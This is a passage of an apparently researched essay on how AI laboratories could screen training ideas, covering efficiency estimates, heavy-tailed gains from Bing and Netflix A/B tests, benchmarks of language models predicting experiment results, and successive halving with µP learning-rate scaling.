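Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that training efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. In the passage Byrnes quotes, Amodei says that leading companies regularly find improvements, often worth about 1.2 times, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10. Seven or eight of the small ones would together produce a fourfold gain. Byrnes doubts the fourfold estimate and suspects double counting. A company that buys more chips may lose efficiency because they are harder to coordinate. If it then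 fixes the problem, it could count the fix as algorithmic progress even though it has only recovered what it lost.

| Source | What improves | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 |
| Gundlach | Speedrun recipes, with data and model size fixed | 1.6 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Efficiency of running models | 3 |
| Amodei, quoted by Byrnes | Training at leading companies | 4 |
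| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training compute for a given benchmark score | 6 (range 1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | The same, including post-training | 10 (range 2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Training compute to catch up with an existing model | 60 |

Scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain the most recent progress, because capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI considers better data a more likely cause.

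Only the first two rows come close to measuring what the re-tests measured, and Patel and Han's figure for model recipes alone is 1.24 times a year. If each success adds 5%, that takes four or five successes a year, or about 150 trials if 3% of them succeed. The public record of small models therefore fits easily with a high failure rate. The leading companies publish too little to tell whether the same is true inside them, which depends on how much of their faster progress comes from data, post-training and a few very large gains.

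## Whether a few ideas carry most of the value

If most progress comes from a few very large gains, the success rate is a poor guide to what screening is worth. A laboratory could correctly reject hundreds of bad ideas and still lose much of the value by rejecting a single great one. How much this matters depends on how much the ideas differ in value.

### How much the best ideas hold

A common model for very unequal values is the Pareto distribution, which economists first used to describe incomes. If every idea is worth at least m, the chance that an idea is worth more than x is

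$$P(X>x)=\left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The tail exponent, α, sets how quickly large values become rare. Values above 2x are 8 times rarer than values above x when α is 3, but only about 2.5 times rarer when α is 1.3, so a lower exponent means a heavier tail.

Now take the top share q of ideas. Setting the probability equal to q gives a cutoff of m × q^(−1/α). In a Pareto distribution, the ideas above any cutoff are worth α/(α − 1) times that cutoff on average. All ideas together average α/(α − 1) times m, so the top ones are worth q^(−1/α) times the overall average. Multiplying by q gives their share of the total value:

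$$\text{share held by the top } q = q^{\,1-1/\alpha}$$

| Tail exponent α | Held by the top 1% | Held by the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 55% | 74% |
| 1.3 | 35% | 59% |
| 2 | 10% | 32% |
| 3 | 5% | 22% |

The formula works only when α is above 1, because otherwise the average is infinite.

### What a heavy tail does to a screen

A screen that drops 10% of good ideas at random loses 10% of their value on average, whatever the tail exponent. The loss is about 10% every time if the tail is thin, but if the tail is heavy, it is usually smaller and occasionally far larger.

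The errors of real screens aren't random, though. Suppose two screens each pass 110 ideas out of 1,000. One ranks ordinary ideas perfectly but rejects the ten best. The other always passes the ten best and chooses the other 100 at random.

| Screen | Ideas judged correctly | Value kept, α = 1.3 | Value kept, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks ordinary ideas perfectly, rejects the ten best | 98% | 27% | 20% |
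| Spots the ten best, picks the rest at random | 82% | 41% | 14% |

The screen that ranks ordinary ideas perfectly is much more accurate by the usual measure. It also keeps more value than the other screen when the distribution of idea values has the thinner tail, but only two-thirds as much with the heavier tail. Accuracy on typical ideas therefore doesn't show whether a screen is worth using.

### Evidence from online product experiments

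The best data on the size of gains come from websites. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows some users a new version of a page and others the old one, then compares how the two groups behave. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, list success rates of 33% at Microsoft, 15% at its search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Netflix and Google Ads, and 8% for Airbnb's search. They warn that the companies may count successes differently.

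Very large successes are much rarer. *Seven rules of thumb for web site experimenters* (2017) estimates that about one in 500 experiments at Bing produces a true breakthrough. At that rate, an apparent breakthrough that passes the usual 5% significance threshold has only about a 3% chance of being real.

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues used Bing's experiments to study whether a company should run a few precise tests or many rough ones in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020). An early draft, *A/B Testing* (2018), analysed 1,466 experiments averaging 19 million users each. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. Half of the measured effects fell within a band 0.036% wide, but the largest was a gain of 1.5%. Staff valued a 1% gain at hundreds of millions of dollars.

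Measured effects include noise, so the researchers modeled each one as a true effect plus normally distributed noise. They assumed the true effects followed a Student's t distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails thin out like a Pareto distribution's. They estimated a tail exponent of 1.15, which means the tails are very heavy. *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes a later version of the paper, in which the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of past gains.

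In their theory, a very small test is almost useless when the exponent is above 3, because its result is too weak to change anyone's mind about an idea. Small tests are valuable when the exponent is below 3, because much of the value lies in effects so large that even a rough test reveals them. For Bing, a test with 1 million users kept 75% of the value of a test with 20 million. Splitting one 20-million-user test among 20 ideas would therefore yield about 15 times as much, if Bing had 20 equally good ideas to test. Azevedo and colleagues estimated that testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would raise the gains by 18%.

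One weakness of the 1.15 exponent is that it describes both large losses and large gains, because a t distribution is symmetric, while a company that discards failures benefits only from the gains. The largest gain on the main measure was seven times the largest loss, so the heavy upper tail is probably real, but the evidence comes from few experiments. For two measures of long-run use, which Bing's engineers consider more important, the exponent was about 4, which would favour large tests. But the measured effects on long-run use varied about as much as expected from noise alone, so they are weak evidence about the true tail.

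Faulty or tiny experiments can also make the distribution of gains look heavy-tailed when it isn't. Azevedo and colleagues removed many experiments for this reason. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues describe an extreme example in *Power Analysis is Essential* (2026). In a published test with 919 visits, rounding the corners of buttons appeared to raise clicks by 55%. In three replications with more than 7 million users in total, the estimated gains were between 0.16% and 0.73%, and none was statistically significant.

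Airbnb's gains look less concentrated than Bing's. The same paper reports that 250 experiments on Airbnb's search raised bookings by 6% in total, with an average gain of 0.3% per success. That works out to about 20 successes, with little room for a very large one.

Running many small tests can be the best strategy even without a heavy tail. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) fitted normal distributions, which have very thin tails, to three groups of experiments at Netflix. If tests cost nothing, the best plan for the group they examined most closely was to run several orders of magnitude more tests, each much smaller. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020) had also studied the thin-tailed case, in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*. The Netflix result shows that a company can't infer a heavy tail from the success of many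 small tests. It doesn't show that Netflix's ideas have a thin tail, because the researchers assumed the normal shape.

### Where model training differs

A small product test draws fewer people from the same population, so its result is noisier but not biased. Shrinking a training run changes the model being tested, and the idea may have a different effect on that model. The finding that testing on one-twentieth of the users keeps 75% of the value therefore does not show how much value would remain with one-twentieth of the compute.

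Testing an idea also takes fewer resources on a website. In Azevedo and colleagues' model, a test uses up only users, and Bing can run many experiments on the same users at once. Each training idea, by contrast, needs its own code, tuning and compute. Sudijono and colleagues found that a fixed cost per test lowers the optimal number of tests, although at the costs they tried, that number was still at least several times what Netflix actually ran.

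Adopting an idea also takes work. If it took none, Sudijono and colleagues would adopt changes on far weaker evidence than the 5% threshold requires, since a useless change does little harm. The 5% threshold became the best choice only when adopting an idea took roughly a year's work by several engineers. A company about to start a very large training run has good reason to be at least that strict, because one bad change can ruin the run.

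Finally, Azevedo and colleagues assumed that gains add up, but many training improvements overlap. They also warn against applying their estimate to other settings, even to newer products.

### Whether machine learning ideas have a heavy tail

The strongest sign that a few ideas carry most of the value is historical. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gains in their reconstruction to two changes, but they included only changes already known to be important.

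They describe the gains as skewed, but their small-scale measurements don't suggest a heavy tail. Of the five components they replaced one at a time, the most valuable accounts for about 37% of the sum of the separate gains, measured in logs. If five values were drawn from an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the largest would make up 46% of their sum on average. But five surviving components are too few to rule out a heavy tail among all the ideas that people tried.

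How much a few ideas dominate also depends on the units, because the same set of ideas can have a heavy tail in percentages and a thin one in logs. Amodei described company improvements that are often 1.2-fold and occasionally tenfold. In percentage terms, the tenfold gain is 45 times as large as the 1.2-fold gain (900% compared with 20%). In logs, which suit gains that multiply, it is only about 13 times as large.

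Failures can also distort estimates of how much value the best ideas carry. Among the 19 Transformer changes that Zhao and colleagues tested, the largest loss was about 18 times the largest gain. A symmetric curve fitted to those results would have a heavy tail, but only because of that loss, which came from a change nobody would adopt.

None of the studies discussed so far fits a tail to the gains from a full set of machine learning ideas, so any exponent for the field is a guess. Speedrun records are a promising source of data, but a single record can bundle several ideas, and the list of records leaves out failures. Agent logs are also promising and include failures, but may contain only a few large gains. The standard error of a tail exponent α is roughly α/√k, where k is the number of ideas in the tail. With five such ideas and an estimate of 1.3, the true exponent could plausibly be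 anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.4, even if every gain had been measured perfectly.

### Whether screens reject the ideas that matter most

Supporters of screening can argue that it matters most when the tail is heavy. Suppose a laboratory can test only a tenth of its ideas. If it chooses at random, it gets 10% of the value on average. With a perfect ranking, it gets 22% when α is 3, but 59% when α is 1.3. Finding a high-value idea early is worth even more, because every later training run benefits.

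Sceptics reply that a real screen is least reliable on these ideas. A screen trained on past results has few large successes to learn from. At Bing's rate of one in 500, a record of 5,000 experiments contains about ten, and a model that never predicted a large success would be right 99.8% of the time. The record is even less useful if the idea is unlike anything tested before. Models tend to underestimate large effects, as the next section shows.

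Bing's screening offers some support for the sceptics. In the area that Azevedo and colleagues knew best, human raters judged new ideas before any A/B test, and about 20% failed this screen. In a preliminary analysis, the ratings predicted the test results poorly, so the rejected ideas may have been about as good as the rest. That is a reason to drop a bad screen, but it isn't evidence that the raters were especially likely to reject ideas with large gains.

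The best-documented case of a large idea nearly missed also comes from Bing. In 2012 an employee proposed a change to how the search engine displayed ad headlines. *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reports that the change needed only a few days of work, but it was one of hundreds of proposals and managers gave it a low priority. When an engineer eventually tested it, revenue rose by 12%, which was worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

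The managers' screen had failed because the idea looked minor, not because it looked odd. A rule to test anything that takes only a few days to build, without trying to judge it first, would have caught it.

Reviewers accepted the Transformer paper for a leading conference in the year it was written, even though abandoning recurrence was a radical change. But reviewers at another leading conference rejected RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that improved greatly on its predecessor, BERT, mainly through longer training, more data and better settings. They thought it lacked novelty. A screen trained on reviewers' decisions could pick up the same preference for novelty, whereas one trained on experimental results might have favoured RoBERTa.

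Three cases can't settle the dispute, and they come from a biased sample. People learn that an idea was wrongly rejected only if someone tests it anyway, and nobody keeps a list of the odd ideas that reviewers were right to reject. Colson, Sibley and Spiegel, in *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas*, suggest that large gains tend to emerge from a series of experiments rather than a single idea. A screen that scores each proposal separately could reject a dull first step that would have led to a large gain.

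A laboratory can look for breakthroughs its screen wrongly rejected by testing some of the rejected ideas, but this takes many tests. If one rejected idea in 500 is a breakthrough, 50 tests have about a 10% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance takes about 1,500 tests. At the pace of Karpathy's agent, 1,500 tests would take less than a week. Running that many isn't practical for a laboratory whose tests each need weeks of work and a large share of its chips.

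## Whether results can be predicted before an experiment is run

Screening works only if someone can predict which ideas will succeed. Since 2025, several teams have measured how well language models predict the results of machine learning experiments, and one team also gave human experts the same questions.

### Choosing between two published ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built the first benchmark for this task. (They are not the Wen and colleagues who compared optimizers.) Each question describes two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways to make a chatbot ignore its safety training, and asks which one won on more of the benchmarks used. The team took ideas and results from conference papers and paired ideas only within a paper, because experimental settings differ between papers. They used 6,000 older pairs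 for training and 1,585 newer ones for testing. Every test pair had at least one idea published after June 2024, when the main model's training data ended.

Their system combines GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the older pairs, with a program that finds and summarizes related papers. It picked the winner in 77% of the test pairs. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% with the same summaries but no fine-tuning, and reasoning models such as o3 did little or no better.

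These scores may understate how well the untuned models can predict results. Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted the pair as wrong if the answer changed. Under that rule, a model that guessed at random each time would score 25% rather than 50%. A model that gave the same answer both times on 70% of pairs, and was right on 74% of those, would score 52%. Some of the gain from fine-tuning could therefore come from more consistent answers.

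To compare the system with people, the team recruited 25 language-processing researchers and chose 45 hard pairs from their field. Five researchers judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system was right on 29 (64.4%), a gap small enough to be luck. Individual researchers agreed with the majority on their pair 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, so the researchers had little shared sense of which ideas would work.

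### What published tables leave out

The main reason to doubt the 77% is that the answers the team treated as correct came from tables in papers, and authors often tune their own method harder than the baseline. A system trained on thousands of such tables could learn to recognize the method the authors favoured instead of the better one. In 2017, a perfect predictor of published scores would have wrongly ranked the LSTM below both of its newer rivals.

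If fair tuning reversed 20% of published results, a system that matches 77% of the published results could match anywhere from 57% to 97% of the fairly tuned ones. It would match 66% if its mistakes were unrelated to the mistakes in the published results, and fewer if it had learned the authors' bias.

Wen and colleagues tested whether the system relied on simpler shortcuts. They added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, checked whether the system favoured newer or longer ideas, and had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible biases. Across the 289 biases tested, accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut gave the right answer and 68.5% where it gave the wrong one. The system therefore wasn't just picking the newer or more complicated idea. But these tests can't detect unequal tuning, because their correct answers come from the same published results.

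Wen and colleagues also tested their system on unpublished ideas. An earlier study had collected 35 new ideas for prompting language models, about half from researchers and half from an AI system, and had paid researchers to carry them out, which took about 103 hours per idea. Excluding ties, their system correctly predicted 63.6% of 33 comparisons between a new idea and its baseline.

This answers part of the objection, since no journal or conference had selected these results. It is still weak evidence, because 63.6% is 21 out of 33, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The score is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the new idea won. If the baseline won two comparisons in three, always choosing the baseline would have scored higher. Prompting methods also have few settings to tune, so the test provides little evidence about training methods,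 where unequal tuning distorts results the most.

### Predicting the size of a change

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) ran every idea themselves instead of taking results from published tables. They took eight past Kaggle competitions, on tasks such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares, and started from a middling solution to each. Three AI models proposed and carried out 288 single changes. The researchers asked for improvements half the time and for plausible changes that would worsen the score the other half. Five models then predicted the new score from the code, its current score and the proposed change.

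The researchers measured each change in standard deviations of the changes on the same task. R² is the share of the variation that predictions and outcomes have in common, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). These are the results for the 269 usable ideas:

| Model | R² | √R² | Predicted the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.62 | 76% |
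| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 69% |

Bansal and colleagues use √R² to estimate what a laboratory would gain by running only the idea a model ranks highest. Let r be the correlation between predictions and outcomes, so that r = √R², and suppose that both follow bell curves. An idea whose prediction is k standard deviations above the average then turns out, on average, r × k standard deviations better than the average idea. If the highest of n predictions is typically m standard deviations above the average, so is the highest of n outcomes, and

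$$\frac{\text{gain from the top-ranked idea}}{\text{gain from the best idea}}=\frac{r\,m}{m}=\sqrt{R^2}$$

With ten ideas, m is 1.54, as in the tuning table in the first section, so the best idea gains 1.54 standard deviations. Opus 5.5's first choice gains 1.08, or 70% as much.

Both gains are measured from the average idea, not from the current score. Suppose the average idea lowers the score by half a standard deviation. The model's first choice then raises the score by 0.58 standard deviations, while the best idea would raise it by 1.04, so the laboratory gets only 56% of the possible improvement.

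The bell curve assumption matters more because it implies that very large gains are rare and that the model's predictions are as reliable for exceptional ideas as for ordinary ones. If the gains have a heavy tail, most of the value may come from one idea, and the result depends on whether the model ranks that idea highly.

The models underestimated the largest effects. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average and Kimi K3 about 0.5. Some underestimation is unavoidable, because a forecaster who can't tell which promising ideas are exceptional should predict a moderate gain for all of them. The reported figures imply that Opus 5.5's predictions were actually slightly too extreme overall. When it predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8. Scaling up its predictions would make them less accurate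 and wouldn't help identify the exceptional ideas.

Half of the ideas were meant to do harm, which also makes the 82% for direction less impressive. Someone who knew only each proposer's intention would have been right about 74% of the time. A laboratory would normally screen only ideas meant to help, which are probably harder to tell apart.

Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but 0.39 for dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, GPT-6 Astra proposed much stronger regularization (a penalty on large weights) for part of the model, expecting it to lower the score. Opus 5.5 predicted a drop of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00.

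Differences in coding skill don't explain much of the error. When two models each implemented the same 66 ideas, their results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other for 58 of them. Luck may explain more, since the team ran each idea only once. The tasks were also small, with a limit of 15 minutes per run, so these results don't show how well the models would predict the effects of changes to a large training run.

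### Why past records helped more than a stronger model

Bansal and colleagues tested how well a model predicts results without data from earlier experiments on the same task. A laboratory usually has such data, and *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps. The study used 2,653 experiments in nine settings, which had taken about 172,000 GPU-hours. Most of the settings involved training small language models from scratch. The others covered further training for mathematics and coding, and making a trained model run faster.

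A language model, usually Claude Opus 5, predicted how much each change would improve on a fixed starting recipe. It made predictions both with and without records of other experiments from the same setting. The researchers also tried a simple nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar past changes and predicts their median gain. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the predicted order was exactly right and 0 means it was unrelated to the real order.

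| Setting | Records shown | Model without records | Model with records | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small OLMo3 model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Further training for mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Further training for coding | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Running a model faster | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

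On average, records raised the correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. Under the same bell-curve assumption, that increase would raise the top-ranked idea's gain from about half of the best idea's gain to nearly four-fifths.

Using a stronger model made less difference than adding records. Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models on the OLMo3 setting. The models' correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them. Raising the reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased Opus 5's correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89.

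The likely reason is that the effect of a change depends on details of the recipe that general knowledge can't supply. For example, a higher learning rate often speeds up training, but it takes a few past runs to tell whether this recipe's rate is already too high. Even the nearest-neighbour method, which uses no general knowledge of machine learning, beat every language model that had no records. This also suggests that many of the test changes were similar to changes in the 320 records, so predictions may be worse for a change unlike anything the laboratory has tried.

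Records from other settings helped less. Wang and colleagues took five of the pretraining settings and predicted results in each using only 244 records from the other four, leaving out near-duplicates of the changes being tested. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73, but the improvement was statistically clear in only three of the five settings. The nearest-neighbour method fell to 0.36, because the same change can have opposite effects on different recipes. It predicted a gain from a variant of the Muon optimizer, for example, because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. But the target recipe already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Opus 5 had predicted this worse result almost exactly without any records.

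The researchers then had each method choose 3 experiments from sets of 16. In the transfer tests, the best of three random choices fell short of the best available change by 0.011 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. Opus 5 fell short by 0.0025 without records, so general knowledge alone removed about three-quarters of the shortfall. With records, it fell short by 0.0012. Both of Opus 5's shortfalls are smaller than the 0.003 to 0.006 by which the score moved when only the random seed changed, so some of the "best" changes may just have been lucky.

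In a longer test, the model chose 24 experiments over eight rounds and saw each round's results before choosing the next. Starting with 244 records from the same setting raised the best gain it found by 15.8%, and starting with records from other settings raised it by 11.6%. The 24 experiments do not include the runs that produced those records, which were ten times as many. A laboratory that already has such records gets the benefit at almost no extra cost. Judging 16 ideas cost about $6.30 and a typical experiment cost about $127, so judging one idea cost about 0.3% as much as testing it.

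*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a related task, predicting the rest of a training run from its first 20%. Showing a model similar runs cut its error on loss curves by 39%, while giving it tools such as literature search added little. In one experiment, a code change took effect only after the part of the run that the models could see. Given a description of the change, two leading models correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs, while picking whichever run was ahead at that point was right only 46% of the time. No method could reliably identify runs that would fail.

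### Why judgement gets worse late in a loop

Every improvement an automated loop keeps becomes part of its next baseline. Ji and Ding tested how this affects predictions, using the AutoSOTA logs described earlier. They built 366 pairs of proposed changes from 39 tasks. In 296 pairs, both changes had started from the same code, but only one had improved the score. In the other 70, both had improved it, and the task was to pick the one that had helped more. Three language models judged each pair in both orders, and a model's verdict counted only if its two answers agreed.

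Early in a loop, the verdicts were right 82.8% of the time. After three or more successful changes, this fell to 56.9%, although the models gave verdicts more often than before. When Ji and Ding also showed the models similar changes from earlier in the same loop, and whether each had worked, late accuracy rose to 83.5%. These percentages leave out pairs without a verdict. Multiplying them by the share of pairs that got one gives a fuller picture:

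| Out of 100 pairs | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, no history | 63 | 13 | 24 |
| Late, no history | 48 | 37 | 15 |
| Late, with similar past attempts | 64 | 13 | 23 |

Most of the drop must come from missing information, because the last two rows cover the same pairs. A judge that isn't given the loop's earlier attempts can't detect that the loop has exhausted a promising direction. Late pairs may also be harder because the obvious improvements are gone.

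More history doesn't always make predictions more accurate. Showing similar past attempts gave 83.5% accuracy. Adding the reasons for past failures lowered it to 80.6%, and showing the full list of past changes instead gave 70.8%. A rule of avoiding whatever resembles a past failure did no better than chance. In one loop, lowering the weight decay had failed, but raising it then worked three times in a row. The failure was a useful clue about which direction to try, which the rule would have discarded.

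Ji and Ding turned this into a procedure called Rehearse, which compares ideas before running one of them. At each step, the agent proposes five changes. A language model compares every pair in both orders, which takes 20 calls, and a change gets one vote for each pair it wins in both orders. The agent runs the change with the most votes and records whether it worked. Later comparisons include the recorded attempts that most resemble each candidate.

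They tested the procedure on Karpathy's nanochat, with 100 experiments per loop and five loops for each version:

| Version | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Propose one change and run it | 7.1% |
| Propose five and run the first | 6.9% |
| Propose five and run the model's choice | 8.4% |
| The same, with similar past attempts shown | 10.7% |

Proposing more ideas didn't help by itself, so the gain came from choosing among them. The full procedure also matched what the ordinary loop reached in 100 experiments after only 54 on image classification and 63 on forecasting. These counts don't include the extra calls the procedure makes.

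This is the most direct evidence that prediction saves compute, but the saving could differ where good ideas are rarer. Most of the test pairs contained exactly one change that had worked. If only 3% of ideas work, 86% of sets of five contain no good idea, so even a judge that always picked the best idea in each set to run would find a success in only 14% of runs. That limits the saving to a factor of 4.7, compared with 33 for a screen that let through only ideas that work. To save more, the agent would have to compare many more ideas at once or reject whole sets without running anything.

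### Research without a clear score

These studies show that models can usefully rank small changes that can be compared by a numerical score, especially if the models can see similar past results. The evidence that they can judge new research directions is much weaker, partly because a correct judgement is harder to define.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used researchers' opinions as the standard in *TASTE*. They had an AI model write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten experienced researchers in the field to score them. At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. The team then had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. From the revised scores, the team kept only pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident and scored one at least two points higher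 than the other on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time.

The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs. Nearly all the others scored within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score has an error of about ten percentage points, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the models.

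The models seem to struggle partly because of how they interpret the task. Baig and colleagues generated each proposal in answer to a question and told the models to give little weight to how well it answered that question, but the models still gave this a lot of weight. On 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time. But nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers was not necessarily wrong about which research would succeed.

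In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six AI models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments inspired by them. For each experiment, the model set a threshold for the result, estimated the chance of passing it, and ranked the experiment against the others in its set of five. Other AI agents then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last.

The forecasts were somewhat informative, with an average squared error of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast that used only the overall pass rate. But a fresh copy of the same model that read only the paper and the five proposals did about as well, so the first copy's extra reading and literature search didn't measurably help.

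The rankings were less useful. A panel of three AI models judged which experiment in each set was most valuable, and the proposing model's top-ranked experiment matched the panel's choice 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Choosing the experiment the model had written first worked about as well as using its ranking, with a measured difference of 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15).

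Only about 5% of the experiments opened a new direction, while 66% built on the paper and 24% checked one of its claims. When the six models ranked proposals as outside judges, they tended to rank the obvious ones higher. They put experiments that went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way first less often than random picking would have. These non-obvious experiments were at least as likely as the rest to count as sound, valuable and new, although they passed their thresholds less often. A screen built on such judgements would therefore favour predictable results over surprising ones, which is a serious weakness if a few unusual ideas account for most of the value. However, Kanke had no human judges for comparison, and two of the three models on the panel were also among the six being tested.

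A screen has to reject bad ideas as well as rank good ones. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, SoundnessBench, from 1,099 real research proposals and asked 12 AI models to judge whether the methods were sound. Kanke reports that the models were strongly biased toward approval. Wrongly approving an idea is the worse error when good ideas are rare.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) offers some evidence that unusual AI proposals deserve to rank low. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on papers available in 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. Experts rated a selection without knowing which were which, and the AI proposals fell furthest behind on their expected chance of success. Those that matched no human paper did worst, which the study interprets as a sign that their directions were weak, not that researchers had missed opportunities. But these ratings are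 also predictions, and Wen and colleagues' experts did no better than chance at predictions of this kind.

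## Whether small, cheap experiments pick the right ideas

A laboratory can test all its ideas on a small model or in short runs, rather than judge them on paper, and then spend more compute only on those that do well. Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, quotes Andrej Karpathy's prediction that leading laboratories will use agents to tune small models, then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". This works only if the ideas that do well in small tests also tend to do well at full size.

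### Successive halving

Suppose a laboratory has 16 ideas and a full-size test takes 16 units of compute. Testing every idea at full size would take 256 units. The laboratory could hold a tournament instead:

| Round | Ideas tested | Units per idea | Units in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | best 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | best 1 | 16 | 16 |

The total is 48 units, 5.3 times less than running the full test on every idea. The saving grows with the number of ideas and the size of the full test. With 256 ideas and a full test of 256 units, five rounds take 1,280 units instead of 65,536, or 51 times less.

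This is a variant of successive halving, which drops the worse half in each round. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) applied the method to tuning. It splits a budget B equally among the rounds, so when s of the original n settings are left, each one trains for a further

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{B}{s\,\lceil\log_2 n\rceil}\right\rfloor$$

units. With 16 settings and a budget of 64, the survivors of each round train for 1, 2, 4 and then 8 more units. Survivors continue from where they stopped, so the winner has trained for 15 units in all.

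Every cut can eliminate the best idea. If the best idea has an 80% chance of surviving each of the two cuts in the table, it wins 64% of tournaments. Finding it then takes 75 units on average, and the saving drops from 5.3 to 3.4.

### Why the best learning rate changes with width

A small test can be misleading because the best settings for a small model may be wrong for a large one. The learning rate causes the most trouble, since its best value depends on the model's width (how many numbers the model uses to represent each token).

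Each output h of a hidden layer is a sum over n inputs, where n is the width. The starting weights are random, so their contributions largely cancel and the sum grows only as the square root of n. Updates don't cancel in this way, because the optimizer computes them from similar inputs to the ones they later multiply. Adam changes each weight by about the learning rate η, so if the inputs have a typical size of 1, one step changes the output by roughly

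$$\Delta h=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta W_i\,x_i\approx\eta\,n$$

With a learning rate of 0.001, that is about 0.26 at a width of 256 but 4.1 at a width of 4,096, which is enough to wreck training. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, showed how to prevent this with the maximal update parametrization, or µP. For hidden layers under Adam, the rule is

$$\eta(n)=\eta_0\,\frac{n_0}{n}$$

where η₀ is the best rate at a small width n₀. A model 16 times as wide gets one-sixteenth of the rate. The layer that turns words into numbers keeps its original rate, because its number of inputs doesn't grow with width. If a researcher lowered a single rate for the whole network, the hidden layers would be stable, but the word representations would barely learn. µP also changes the starting size of the output weights and the scaling of the attention scores.

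In their largest demonstration, Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. Tuning took 7% as much compute as the final training run. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 when they retrained GPT-3 with its original settings. The settings weren't the only difference between the two large models, though. The retrained one mistakenly used an older way of encoding word positions, and the one with the copied settings used higher numerical precision.

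A smaller experiment on translation is better evidence. The same compute was enough to try either 5 settings on the full model or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. Over 25 repeats of each search, the median translation score was 35.33 with settings from the narrow model and 35.00 with settings tuned on the full model. Training diverged when the narrow model's settings were copied without µP.

µP has limits. It doesn't cover settings that control overfitting, such as dropout, and it worked reliably only above certain minimum sizes, such as a width of about 256 and 5,000 training steps. It also isn't clear why it is so useful. The best learning rate has to settle at a small width while the loss keeps improving with size, and Yang and colleagues had no theoretical explanation for this.

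Qiu and colleagues extended the rule to Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, and to models with 3 to 192 layers. Each optimizer needs its own version. Muon already fixes the strength of each update, so its learning rate for hidden layers stays the same when all layers widen together. With some other optimizers, the best rate still drifted, because the theory assumes infinitely wide networks. Processing each matrix in fixed-size blocks largely solved this. Qiu and colleagues also warn that µP may set the rate too high when width changes more than tenfold.

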